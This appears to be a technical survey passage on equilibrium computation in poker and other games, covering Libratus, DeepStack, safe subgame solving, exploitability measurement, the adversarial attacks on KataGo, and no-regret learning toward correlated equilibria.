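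Johanson and colleagues developed CFR-BR, a method that needs fewer computing resources. The abstracted player runs CFR as usual, while the opponent plays a best response in the full game on every iteration. A best responder never has positive regret, so the proof that low regret leads to equilibrium still applies.

A complete best response took 76 processor-days to compute, too long to repeat on every iteration. The practical version samples some public cards, computes the opponent's best response for play after them, and then discards it. The opponent uses ordinary CFR in the earlier rounds. This cut the memory for the opponent's strategy to about 1 gigabyte. In the abstraction used for the least exploitable limit strategy then known, CFR-BR reduced exploitability from 104.4 to 41.2 mbb/game.

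The safer CFR-BR strategies lost to the ordinary CFR strategies by 17 to 26 mbb/game on two smaller abstractions. They gave up some winnings against opponents within the abstraction to limit losses to opponents outside it.

CFR-BR cannot improve on the best strategy its abstraction can express, and in no-limit hold'em even a single exact best response is infeasible to compute. Libratus therefore abandoned much of its abstraction during play.

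### The blueprint

Libratus's first module solves an abstraction in advance to produce a strategy that Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint. The abstraction keeps all hands separate in the first two betting rounds. It groups 55 million hands into 2.5 million buckets in the third round, and 2.4 billion into 1.25 million in the fourth. Most of its bet sizes are simple fractions or multiples of the pot, which were common in earlier programs. The module runs Monte Carlo CFR but usually skips actions with very negative regret, which makes it about three times faster.

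Libratus follows the blueprint only early in a hand. From the third round on, or sooner if the rest of the game is small enough, it uses the blueprint only to estimate what each hand is worth. A crude abstraction can give good estimates even when it produces a bad strategy. In a two-round no-limit game, Brown and Sandholm solved an abstraction 0.02 percent of the full game's size. A perfect opponent could win 112 mbb/game against one of the resulting strategies, compared with 37 against optimal play. The abstraction's estimate of the latter figure was 35.

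### Why solving a subgame alone is unsafe

A chess program can search forward from the current position and ignore how the game got there. In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) use a coin game to show why this fails when information is hidden. One player, the owner, sees a coin land heads or tails and then either sells it or plays on. The owner gains 0.50 by selling on heads and loses 0.50 by selling on tails. If the owner plays on, the other player guesses how the coin landed. The owner loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong.

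The guesser's best strategy is to say heads 25 percent of the time. The owner then earns 0.50 by playing on with heads and −0.50 with tails, the same as by selling, and so averages 0. If the two selling prices are swapped, the guesser should say heads 75 percent of the time, even though the guessing part of the game is the same. How the guesser should guess depends on what the owner could have earned by selling, although the guesser acts only when the owner has not sold.

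Earlier poker programs dealt with this by assuming that the opponent had followed the blueprint up to the current point, a method called unsafe subgame solving. Suppose that in the blueprint the owner plays on with three quarters of heads coins and half of tails coins. The coin is heads 60 percent of the time when the guesser acts, so the program always guesses heads. An owner who notices this can sell every heads coin, play on with every tails coin, and average 0.75.

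### The augmented subgame

Libratus's second module makes no such assumption about the opponent. It builds and solves a modified version of the subgame in four steps:

1. Deal the opponent a random hand, and deal Libratus a hand according to how likely its own earlier play was to bring each hand to this point.
2. Let the opponent either take a fixed payoff and stop, or enter the subgame. The payoff is an estimate, based on the blueprint, of what the opponent's hand is worth here.
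3. Solve this game with every hand kept separate.
4. Use Libratus's half of the solution and discard the opponent's.

Suppose first that the payoffs in step 2 are exactly what each hand could earn against the blueprint. If a new strategy let some hand earn more, the opponent would enter the subgame with that hand. The solver therefore has to keep every hand from earning more than its payoff, which it can always do by reusing the blueprint. This makes the new strategy safe, meaning no more exploitable than the blueprint, whatever the opponent did earlier.

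In the coin game, suppose the blueprint has the guesser say heads half the time, say tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeit, which costs 1. Against this, playing on is worth 0 to the owner with heads and 0.50 with tails, so these are the payoffs for stopping. Different methods give the following results:

| Guesser's method | Says heads | Most the owner can average |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50% (forfeits 25%) | 0.50 |
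| Unsafe solving | 100% | 0.75 |
| Maxmargin | 62.5% | 0.375 |
| Maxmargin with gifts | 50% | 0.25 |
| Best possible | 25% | 0 |

Maxmargin tries to lower the value of every hand below its payoff for stopping, and makes the smallest of these reductions as large as possible. Here it lowers both values by 0.25. The method in the next row also accounts for the owner's mistakes. An owner who plays on with heads gives up the 0.50 from selling, which Brown and Sandholm call a gift. The guesser can therefore let heads earn up to 0.50 more without making playing on worthwhile, and concentrate on tails. In poker, a player should fold a seven and a two of different suits immediately, so Libratus guards less against that hand in later rounds.

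### How errors in the estimates matter

Payoffs based on the opponent's best response to the blueprint guarantee safety but lead to overcautious play. Libratus instead estimates what each of the opponent's hands would earn if Libratus played the subgame as well as possible. If the estimates are bad, the new strategy can be more exploitable than the blueprint, but Brown and Sandholm proved a limit on its exploitability. Let s* be the least exploitable strategy that differs from the blueprint only in the subgames. If every estimate is within D of what that hand could earn against s*, maxmargin solving produces a strategy that is at most 2D more exploitable than s*.

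Each estimate is off by at most D, so no hand earns more than D above its estimate against s*. Maxmargin minimizes the largest excess over the estimates, so no hand earns more than D above its estimate against the Maxmargin solution either. But the estimate may itself be D too high, so a hand can earn up to 2D more against that solution than against s*.

The theorem does not cover mistakes in the blueprint's early rounds, because s* has them too, and no one could calculate D for the full game. Brown and Sandholm got much better results by combining estimates with a simpler method called resolving, which keeps each hand at or below its payoff but does not try to maximise the margin. The theorem was proved only for the maxmargin version.

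### Tests on smaller games

Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability exactly in three shortened versions of no-limit hold'em, in mbb/game:

| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe solving | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe solving | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

(Their 2017 paper gives figures a tenth as large for the small game, but the ratios are the same.)

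Unsafe solving did best in the small game, but in the large two-round game it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable. It had worked well with two cruder blueprints for the same game, cutting exploitability from 283.7 to 65.6 and from 165.2 to 38.2. In a game too large for exploitability to be measured, the designers would have had no warning that a better blueprint would lead to a worse result. The "safe" figures come from a version that uses estimates and gifts, so the strict guarantee does not apply to it. That version still reduced exploitability in all three games.

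### Unexpected bets and overnight repairs

Rounding $101 to $100 does little harm, but the best response to a bet of $150 may differ a lot from the best response to $100 or $200. When an opponent makes a bet outside the model in the later rounds, Libratus adds the bet and solves a new augmented subgame that starts after it. The payoff for stopping is the most that the opponent's hand could have earned from an action already in the model, so the opponent should gain nothing by choosing an unusual size. Libratus repeats this after every further unexpected bet, which is why the method is called nested subgame solving. In a small game with one bet size missing from the model, rounding left the program exploitable for 1,465 mbb/game, and nested safe solving reduced this to 119.

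Libratus still rounded most bets in the first two rounds, where solving the rest of the hand in real time would have required too crude an abstraction. The third module, the self-improver, reduced the errors from this rounding. After each day of the match, it looked for first-round bet sizes that the opponents used often and that were far from any size in the blueprint. It computed responses to a few of them, and Libratus added the responses that had converged well enough by morning.

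Libratus mostly avoided using records of its opponents' play to exploit their mistakes, because a program that changes its strategy to exploit someone usually becomes exploitable itself. Instead, it used the opponents' bets to find gaps in its own strategy, and filled them with approximate equilibrium play that should work against anyone. Some repairs were a partial exception because they assumed that the opponent would always choose the new bet size. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that this is riskier, so Libratus used these repairs only when the opponent chose that size most of the time.

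### The 2017 match

Before facing humans, Libratus played Baby Tartanian8, the strongest earlier program. The blueprint alone lost by 8 ± 15 mbb/game, but with nested subgame solving, Libratus won by 63 ± 28 mbb/game. Most of its advantage therefore came from the calculations it made during play.

The match against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou lasted 20 days and 120,000 hands. Libratus won by 147 mbb/game overall (p = 0.0002) and beat each of the four. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that Libratus's "overbets", bets larger than the pot, were not part of top-level play at the time.

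This result does not measure Libratus's exploitability. The professionals had good reason to look for weaknesses, since $120,000 of the prize money depended on their results, but four people playing for 20 days are far from a perfect adversary. A large win may also reflect the losers' mistakes more than the winner's soundness, and an equilibrium player, though unexploitable, may only break even with a very exploitable opponent.

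### DeepStack

DeepStack, a program developed at the same time by researchers in Alberta and Prague, solves the game again every time it has to act instead of using a blueprint. It uses each solution for one action and then discards it. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, call this method continual re-solving. Between decisions the program keeps two lists. One gives the probability that DeepStack would hold each possible hand, given how it has played so far. The other gives a value for each hand the opponent might hold, and these values become the payoffs for stopping in the next augmented subgame. DeepStack updates both lists when it acts or when new cards appear. It changes neither when the opponent acts, so it never has to round an opponent's bet.

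Early in a hand, DeepStack searches only to the end of the current betting round and uses neural networks to estimate the value of later play. The value of a poker hand depends on what both players are likely to hold, so the networks take both players' hand probabilities, the public cards and the pot size, and return a value for every possible hand, whereas a chess program's network can return a single value for each position. The team trained the networks on 10 million random third-round situations and 1 million second-round ones.

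If the networks' errors are below ε and each solution takes T iterations of CFR, the strategy's exploitability is below

k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. To act within about five seconds, however, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes, and Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this voids the guarantee.

DeepStack beat 33 professionals by 492 mbb/game over 44,852 hands. Eleven of them finished the planned 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of those eleven by a statistically significant margin after a correction for luck. Brown and Sandholm object that these players did not specialise in two-player no-limit hold'em, and that DeepStack had not been shown to beat earlier top programs. However, a limited automated attack that found huge weaknesses in abstraction-based programs found none in DeepStack.

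### Later programs

Later programs learned more through self-play. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) describes ReBeL as one of several programs that used neural networks to extend CFR's methods to larger games. Student of Games, published in 2023, used one learning algorithm for games with and without hidden information. Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus applied search to six-player poker, where the two-player guarantees do not hold.

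Libratus and DeepStack consider every hand that either player might hold, which is manageable in hold'em because there are only 1,326 two-card hands. In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, so there are far too many possible positions to list. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) introduced Obscuro, which searches only some of these positions and was the first program to play the game at a superhuman level.

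Programs can also play well without search. In Stratego, where players hide the identities of their pieces, the game tree is so hard to expand that researchers have relied on self-play reinforcement learning, which directly adjusts a neural network to choose winning actions more often. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used this approach for a real-time strategy game in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, their program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

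Fan and Farina have now applied it to no-limit hold'em. They reduced the noise that players' random choices of action add to the training signal, and their program beat Slumbot, a strong older program, without searching during play. The win is weak evidence about their program's worst case, since Moravčík and colleagues had found the 2016 version of Slumbot to be highly exploitable. Fan and Farina have better evidence from smaller games where they could measure exploitability exactly, and where their method lowered it by more than 15 percent compared with similar methods.

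Recent work has also improved the augmented subgame itself. In the coin game, the guesser's blueprint is one valid solution under resolving, even though it forfeits a quarter of the time. The owner can always take the payoff and stop, so forfeiting doesn't worsen the guesser's result in the augmented subgame. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows that solutions can be equally good in the augmented subgame and still differ greatly in exploitability in the full game. The paper's method makes the opponent enter with every hand at least occasionally, in proportions based on the blueprint. Forfeiting then worsens the guesser's result, so the solver avoids it.

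This refinement reduced exploitability by more than half in some cases. Combined with resolving, it did about as well as unsafe solving and was still guaranteed never to do worse than the blueprint, though it needed more iterations to converge fully. Kubíček and colleagues also found that maxmargin can rule out good strategies that resolving allows, which may explain why resolving had worked better in DeepStack's early tests. They tested the refinement in Leduc hold'em, liar's dice and the card game Goofspiel, but have yet to try it in full hold'em or Fog of War chess.

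## How exploitability is measured and what limited attackers reveal

To measure a strategy's exploitability, researchers have to find a best response to it. This is easier than finding an equilibrium because one player's strategy stays fixed. The computation takes almost no time in a small game like Leduc hold'em and is large but manageable in limit hold'em. Nobody can do it in no-limit hold'em, so researchers pit limited attackers against a program and record how much the attackers win.

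### Exact best responses in limit hold'em

A program finds a best response by working backwards from the ends of the game. It weights each payoff by the probability that the deal and the opponent's strategy lead to it. At each of its own information sets, it adds up the weighted payoffs for each action over all the hands the opponent might hold, and keeps the action with the highest total. At the opponent's decisions and at each deal, it adds up the totals from all the branches. The total at the start of the game is what the best response earns. The strategy's exploitability is the average of this total over the two seats.

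This calculation usually visits every state of the game once. For limit hold'em, that would take ten years even at three billion states per second. In 2011, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues cut the work to 76 processor-days with four changes, described in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*.

The first and most important change was to go through the public events of a hand (the bets and the face-up cards) and handle all the private hands at each point together. The opponent's strategy cannot respond to cards the opponent has not seen, so its probability of playing to a given point with a given hand is the same for all 1,326 hands the best responder could hold. The old method looked up this probability separately for each of those hands, while the new one looks it up once. The researchers estimated that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.

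The second change speeds up showdowns. The program sorts hands by strength and moves up the list, keeping running totals of the probability that the opponent's hand is weaker or stronger. It then corrects for the fact that two players can't hold the same card. This was 7.7 times faster than comparing every pair of hands. Third, the program treats deals that differ only in their suits as one deal, as long as the strategy does too, which makes the tree 21.5 times smaller. Finally, the program splits play after the first three public cards into 24,570 separate problems that take about four and a half minutes each. The whole calculation takes just over a day on 72 processors and gives an exact answer.

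Johanson's group measured the exploitability of programs entered in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, with their developers' cooperation. The table also gives each program's result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked entrant, in mbb/game.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (first version) | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean (second version) | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
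| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

The top-ranked program was more than twice as exploitable as either version of Hyperborean, which it narrowly beat or tied. Match results do give a lower bound on exploitability. Rockhopper's win over Littlerock shows that an opponent can win at least 77 mbb/game from Littlerock, but a perfect opponent could win more than five times that.

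In Leduc hold'em, finer abstractions had sometimes produced more exploitable strategies. But when Johanson and colleagues calculated exact exploitability for four ways of grouping hands in limit hold'em, larger abstractions gave less exploitable strategies with each of them.

Polaris, a program that played professionals in 2008, included strategies computed for altered versions of poker, such as one that paid the winner of each hand 7 percent extra. The designers wanted more aggressive play against weak opponents and expected the added aggression to be an exploitable mistake. In the real game, however, this strategy was exploitable for 227 mbb/game, slightly less than the 235 for a strategy computed with the correct payoffs. Researchers could learn this only by measuring the strategies, not from how they were computed. The reason is unclear, but the altered payoffs may have hidden some of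 the errors introduced by the abstraction.

### Why limited attackers give only a lower bound

When an exact best response is out of reach, researchers can still search among a smaller set of opponents. Class-relative exploitability is the most that any opponent in a specified, limited class can win above its game value. For a class C of opposing strategies, it is

exploit_C(σ₁) = max over σ₂ in C of u₂(σ₁, σ₂) − v₂.

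If C contains every strategy, this is ordinary exploitability. Leaving strategies out can lower the maximum but never raise it, so class-relative exploitability is a lower bound on the full figure. An attacker who wins 100 mbb/game therefore proves that a program is exploitable for at least that much, but a program that loses nothing to one attacker may still be exploitable by another.

In the bluffing game from the first section, measured exploitability depends heavily on the class of attackers. If the opponent calls only 30 percent of bets, the best reply is to bluff every time, which earns 0.85, or 0.10 more than the game's value. But if the class contains only bettors who never bluff, the most they can earn is 0.65. The class-relative figure is then −0.10, which makes the caller look better than unexploitable. The figure can be negative because a limited class may contain no strategy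 good enough to earn the game's value. Against an opponent who calls 70 percent of bets, the same bettors earn 0.85 and reveal the full exploitability of 0.10.

A class of attackers can be limited in the bets it may make, the cards it can tell apart, how far it looks ahead or how long it may compute. Limits on computing time come up again later, in the discussion of polynomial-time traders who test a reasoner's beliefs.

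### Local best response

The standard limited attacker for no-limit poker is local best response, described in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) and designed to require little computation. It plays ordinary hands against a program without seeing the program's cards, but it has full access to the program's strategy, so it can look up what the program would do with any hand.

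The attacker keeps a list, called the program's range, of the probability that the program holds each possible hand. At the start, every hand that contains none of the attacker's own cards is equally likely. When the program acts, the attacker updates the range by Bayes' rule, multiplying each hand's probability by the probability that the program would take that action with that hand, then rescaling the results to sum to 1.

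To choose its own action, the attacker looks one move ahead and assumes that nobody will bet again afterwards. Let P be the pot, k the amount it must add to call, and w its chance of winning against the program's range once all the cards are out. Folding is worth 0, and calling is worth

wP − (1 − w)k.

For a raise of a further amount a, the attacker first works out the probability f that the program folds. It then recalculates its chance of winning against the hands that would not fold, w′. The raise is worth

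fP + (1 − f)[w′(P + a) − (1 − w′)(k + a)].

The attacker takes the action with the highest value, or folds if none is above zero.

Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot in the last round, and the attacker's hand beats the program's weak hands but loses to its strong ones. The program's range is 40 percent strong and 60 percent weak. The program checks with a quarter of its strong hands and half of its weak ones, so after it checks, its range is 25 percent strong and 75 percent weak. Checking is therefore worth 75 chips to the attacker. If the attacker bets 100, the program folds a third of its weak hands and calls with the rest of its range. The probability of a fold, f, is then 0.25, and the weak share of the calling hands, w′, is 2/3. The bet is worth 25 + 0.75 × (2/3 × 200 − 1/3 × 100) = 100 chips, which is more than checking is worth, so the attacker bets.

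Because the attacker plays a legal strategy, it cannot win more on average than a best response would. It can win much less, since it often bets too early. Against a player who always calls, the best response is to wait for all the cards and then bet everything with the better half of hands, which earns about 50 big blinds per hand with 200-blind stacks. Local best response bets everything as soon as its chance of winning passes one half, and it earned 34. It earned 49 when Lisý and Bowling made it check or call through the first two rounds, because it had been choosing poorly among the options they removed.

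### Programs that did worse than folding

In the 2016 competition, the three best no-limit programs beat each other by less than 24 mbb/game. Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-placed programs, Slumbot and Act1, along with two earlier competition programs from the University of Alberta. The winner, Baby Tartanian8, was not available in time. At 97.5 percent confidence, each of the four was exploitable for more than 3,180 mbb/game, which is over four times the 750 mbb/game a player loses by folding every hand.

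The attacker still won between 2,597 and 4,040 mbb/game when it could bet only the size of the pot or all its chips. These programs almost always had those bets in their models, so most of the weakness came from grouping different hands together. Even when the attacker could only call or fold, it won at least 407 mbb/game against each program.

Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition, yet the attacker won at most 3,302 mbb/game from Act1 and 4,020 from Slumbot. Both figures are lower bounds on exploitability. Lisý and Bowling call Act1 the least exploitable program in their experiments, but it could be more exploitable than Slumbot if it has weaknesses that this attacker misses.

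### A program that beat its attacker

Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that kept every hand separate but modeled only pot-sized and all-in bets. It played with stacks of 100 big blinds. Three attackers got very different results:

| Attacker | Winnings (mbb/game) |
|---|---|
| Local best response, limited to the program's own bet sizes | −536 |
| Exact best response, limited to the same bet sizes | 90 |
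| Local best response, with 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds | 2,403 |

The first attacker looked only one move ahead, which was not enough to find the program's weakness. It lost heavily, although the program was exploitable for at least 90 mbb/game with the same bets. The third attacker also looked only one move ahead, but it could make bets that the program had to round to a size in its model. Anyone who had run only the first test would have thought the program very safe.

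Moravčík and colleagues ran local best response against DeepStack in four settings, and the attacker lost in all of them, by between 383 and 775 mbb/game. One setting targeted play just after the first three public cards, where DeepStack depends most on its neural networks. In another, the attacker used the 56 bet sizes that had won 2,403 mbb/game from the program above. These probably failed because DeepStack never rounds its opponent's bets. The results are good evidence that DeepStack lacks the large flaws of earlier programs, but, as its designers acknowledge, they do not show that it has no flaws.

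Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) report in *OpenHoldem* that local best response lost by 336 mbb/game to a poker program they had trained by reinforcement learning. They take this as a sign of low exploitability, though not as proof that the program is flawless. That interpretation is generous, since an attacker with the wrong choice of bets lost by more to a highly exploitable program.

### Attackers that learn

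Local best response works only in poker, because it relies on rules of thumb about betting and showdowns. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) proposed a more general attacker. If one player's strategy never changes, the other player can treat it as part of the environment, like the deal of the cards. Finding a best response is then an ordinary single-player learning problem.

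Their attacker combines a neural network with a tree search. At each decision it samples the opponent's hidden cards, with probabilities calculated from the opponent's actual strategy, and searches ahead from there. The network estimates how good the resulting positions are and which actions to try first, and it learns from the results of the search and the games.

Timbers and colleagues compared their attacker with an exact best response in Leduc hold'em and liar's dice, where it found between 86 and nearly 100 percent of the true exploitability. They also ran it in no-limit hold'em with a few bet sizes, against simple strategies whose exploitability they could calculate. Against a player who acts at random, it found 99 percent of the exploitability, while local best response found 65 percent. Against a player who always calls, it found only 69 percent, while local best response found 99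 percent. Local best response does well there because it assumes that betting will stop after its next move, which suits an opponent who never raises.

Learning a best response is also slow. In Leduc hold'em, it took 150 seconds, about five million times as long as the 30 microseconds needed to compute an exact one. The method makes sense only when the exact calculation is impossible.

An attacker can also fail for reasons unrelated to the target's strength. In chess, the attacker learned to beat an early version of a program modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, but not later versions. Timbers and colleagues think it never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. The chess program could not beat the standard program Stockfish above level 5, so opponents that could beat it did exist.

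In chess and Go, exact exploitability would not be very informative. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play with a program that always resigns. A perfect opponent beats both every time, so both are as exploitable as possible. They suggest measuring instead how much training an attacker needs before it starts winning.

### The attacks on KataGo

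KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program, and far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether this had removed its easily exploited weaknesses in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, by training attackers against a frozen copy. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. They used the network during search to predict KataGo's replies. They learned only from their own moves, so that they would not learn to imitate KataGo. They started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as they improved.

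The first attacker was trained with 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. It left a few stones scattered in territory that KataGo controlled, and KataGo passed too early. The attacker then passed as well, which ended the game. Under the computer rules that KataGo was trained on, the territory containing those stones did not count. The attacker in Timbers's experiments had beaten its Go program in a similar way. Because such wins could be dismissed as a quirk of scoring, Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

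They trained a second attacker against this repaired version, and it found a more serious weakness. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training the attacker took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, more than enough to beat the best humans, the attacker won 97 percent of games. At ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 36 of 50 games.

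The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who themselves lose to KataGo, so the three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had argued that such cycles should become rarer in games like Go as players get stronger.

The trick is also simple enough for a person to learn. A Go expert on the research team studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He also won after giving the program nine free stones, a head start that a human professional would almost never lose with. Other people have since used the trick against several other top programs.

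### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that a small share of games, 0.08 percent at first, started from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new version of KataGo, and it won 47 percent of games using a slightly different ring.

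This pattern has continued. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. For the first, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the second, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, to test whether the network type caused the weakness. The table gives the win rates of attackers trained against each version.

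| Target | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with new attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer-based program | 65,536 | 78% |

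All these attackers used some form of the ring. The variations look minor to humans and are about equally easy for them to stop, but a program that had learned to handle one often failed against another. The team also found an unrelated trick that beat the December 2023 version in 91 percent of games at 512 positions per move. It gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, in a spot where the rule against repeating a position stops it from taking one back.

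The defences had some effect. After the nine rounds, a new attacker trained with less than 5 percent of its target's training compute won 81 percent of games when the target searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when the target searched 4,096. A different attacker still won 42 percent of games when the target searched 65,536 positions per move.

The transformer result makes the type of network an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents or using methods that aim directly at an equilibrium. A defending program could also keep learning during play, so that the attacker no longer faces a fixed opponent.

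### Strength, resistance and unexploitability

Three properties are easy to confuse in these results: strength against the opponents a program usually meets, resistance to one class of attackers, and unexploitability by any opponent. An unexploitable program resists every class of attackers, but it does not necessarily win the most. Timbers and colleagues matched a nearly perfect Leduc hold'em strategy, computed with CFR+, against a badly flawed program, and the strategy won only 30 percent of what a best response would have won.

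A weaker player can resist an attack better than a stronger one. Human amateurs can't beat KataGo, but they resist the ring attack better than KataGo does. Resistance to one class of attackers also doesn't carry over to another, even when the classes look similar. A defence against one existing ring attacker covers a class with a single member, and Tseng and colleagues found that such defences take little compute compared with the attack. It is much harder to resist every attacker that could be trained with a given amount of compute, because that class includes attackers nobody has trained yet.

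Unless a strategy is an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, anyone who claims that it resists exploitation has to specify what the attackers know, how much they can compute, and whether they can keep learning after the defender stops.

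## What no-regret play guarantees outside two-player zero-sum games

Most poker tables seat more than two players, and most dealings outside games, such as pricing and bargaining, are not zero-sum. In these settings, low regret no longer implies low exploitability. It still limits how the players can behave jointly, but protects each player much less.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Suppose that any number of players repeat a game for T rounds. Let μ(a) be the share of rounds in which they played the combination of actions a, and write a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone except player i. The distribution μ is a coarse correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every fixed action b,

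sum over a of μ(a)[uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a)] ≤ 0.

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains coarse correlated equilibrium using a mediator who draws a combination of actions from a distribution μ and privately tells each player their part. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would do better by committing to one fixed action before hearing the advice than by following it.

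No-regret learners approach this set because the sum above is player i's average regret for b over the T rounds, with the rounds grouped by what everyone played. If every player's average regret is at most e, every such sum is at most e. As e tends to zero, μ gets arbitrarily close to the set. The argument works for any number of players and any payoffs, but μ may keep moving within the set instead of settling on one equilibrium.

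The players' joint record of play forms the equilibrium, but their separate average strategies may not. Hartline uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores −6 for both players. Suppose both players alternate between scissors and paper, with one playing scissors whenever the other plays paper. Each averages 0, and no fixed action would have done better, since rock also averages 0 and paper or scissors would have tied half the time. CFR outputs each player's average strategy, which here is half paper and half scissors. If the players followed these averages independently, they would tie half the time and average −3 per round, and either could improve by switching to rock. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where the average strategies form a Nash equilibrium whenever neither player has regret (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012,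 *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*).

### An equilibrium of dominated actions

A coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of actions that no sensible player would choose. In an example from Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, two players each choose A, B, A⁻ or B⁻. They earn 1 if their letters match and 0 if not, and a player who chooses a version with a minus sign also pays a small penalty ε. The row player's payoffs are:

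| | A | B | A⁻ | B⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A⁻ | 1 − ε | −ε | 1 − ε | −ε |
| B⁻ | −ε | 1 − ε | −ε | 1 − ε |

A always earns ε more than A⁻, and B always earns ε more than B⁻, so A⁻ and B⁻ are strictly dominated. If both players choose A⁻ in odd rounds and B⁻ in even rounds, their letters always match and each earns 1 − ε per round. A player who had chosen A every time, or B every time, would have matched only half the time and averaged 0.5. As long as ε is at most 1/2, neither player has any regret, although both have played only dominated actions.

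Regret matching avoids this outcome. Each round adds ε more to the regret for A than to the regret for A⁻, so after T rounds the two differ by εT. The regret for any action is at most a fixed multiple of √T, so the regret for A⁻ eventually turns negative, and the player stops choosing it as long as some other action has positive regret. Brown and Sandholm (2019) note that CFR likewise eliminates strictly dominated actions in every finite game, along with any that become dominated once those are gone. Low regret alone does not provide this protection, which comes from how the algorithms work.

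### Swap regret and correlated equilibrium

Swap regret, a stricter measure, compares what a player earned with what they would have earned by replacing each action with a fixed substitute, such as A for every A⁻ and B for every B⁻. In the example above, that swap keeps the letters matched and earns the player ε more in every round, so both players have swap regret even though they have no ordinary regret.

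A correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann defined in 1974, is a joint distribution from which no such swap is profitable. For every player i and every rule φ that assigns a substitute to each action,

sum over a of μ(a)[uᵢ(φ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a)] ≤ 0.

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator advises each player on what to do, and no player can expect to gain by disobeying, even after hearing their own advice. The earlier proof still works with swap regret in place of regret, so if every player's average swap regret tends to zero, the empirical distribution of their joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

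In Hartline's rock-paper-scissors game, both players lose 6 when they tie. An even mix over the six combinations that don't tie is a correlated equilibrium. A player told to play paper knows that the other will play rock or scissors with equal probability, so paper averages 0, while switching to rock or scissors would produce a tie half the time. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players mix evenly and independently, so they tie a third of the time and each lose an average of 2 per round. Both therefore do better in the correlated equilibrium.

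Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to turn any no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret. With k actions, the player runs k copies of the algorithm, each of which learns what to play in place of one action. In each round, every copy recommends a mix of actions. The player then finds probabilities that stay the same when each action is replaced by its copy's recommendation. With two actions, suppose the first copy recommends switching to action 2 a fifth of the time and the second recommends switching to action 1 two fifths of the time. The player chooses action 1 with probability 2/3 and action 2 with probability 1/3, so that a switch in either direction has probability 2/15. Each copy learns from the payoffs multiplied by the probability of its own action. The player's swap regret is at most k times the largest regret of any copy.

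### Why equilibrium play stops protecting a player

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player can independently choose any equilibrium strategy, and the two strategies will still form an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm use the Lemonade Stand Game to show how this can fail in other games. Several players each choose a point on a ring and want to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player computes an equilibrium alone and takes a position from it, the positions will probably come from different equilibria and won't be evenly spaced.

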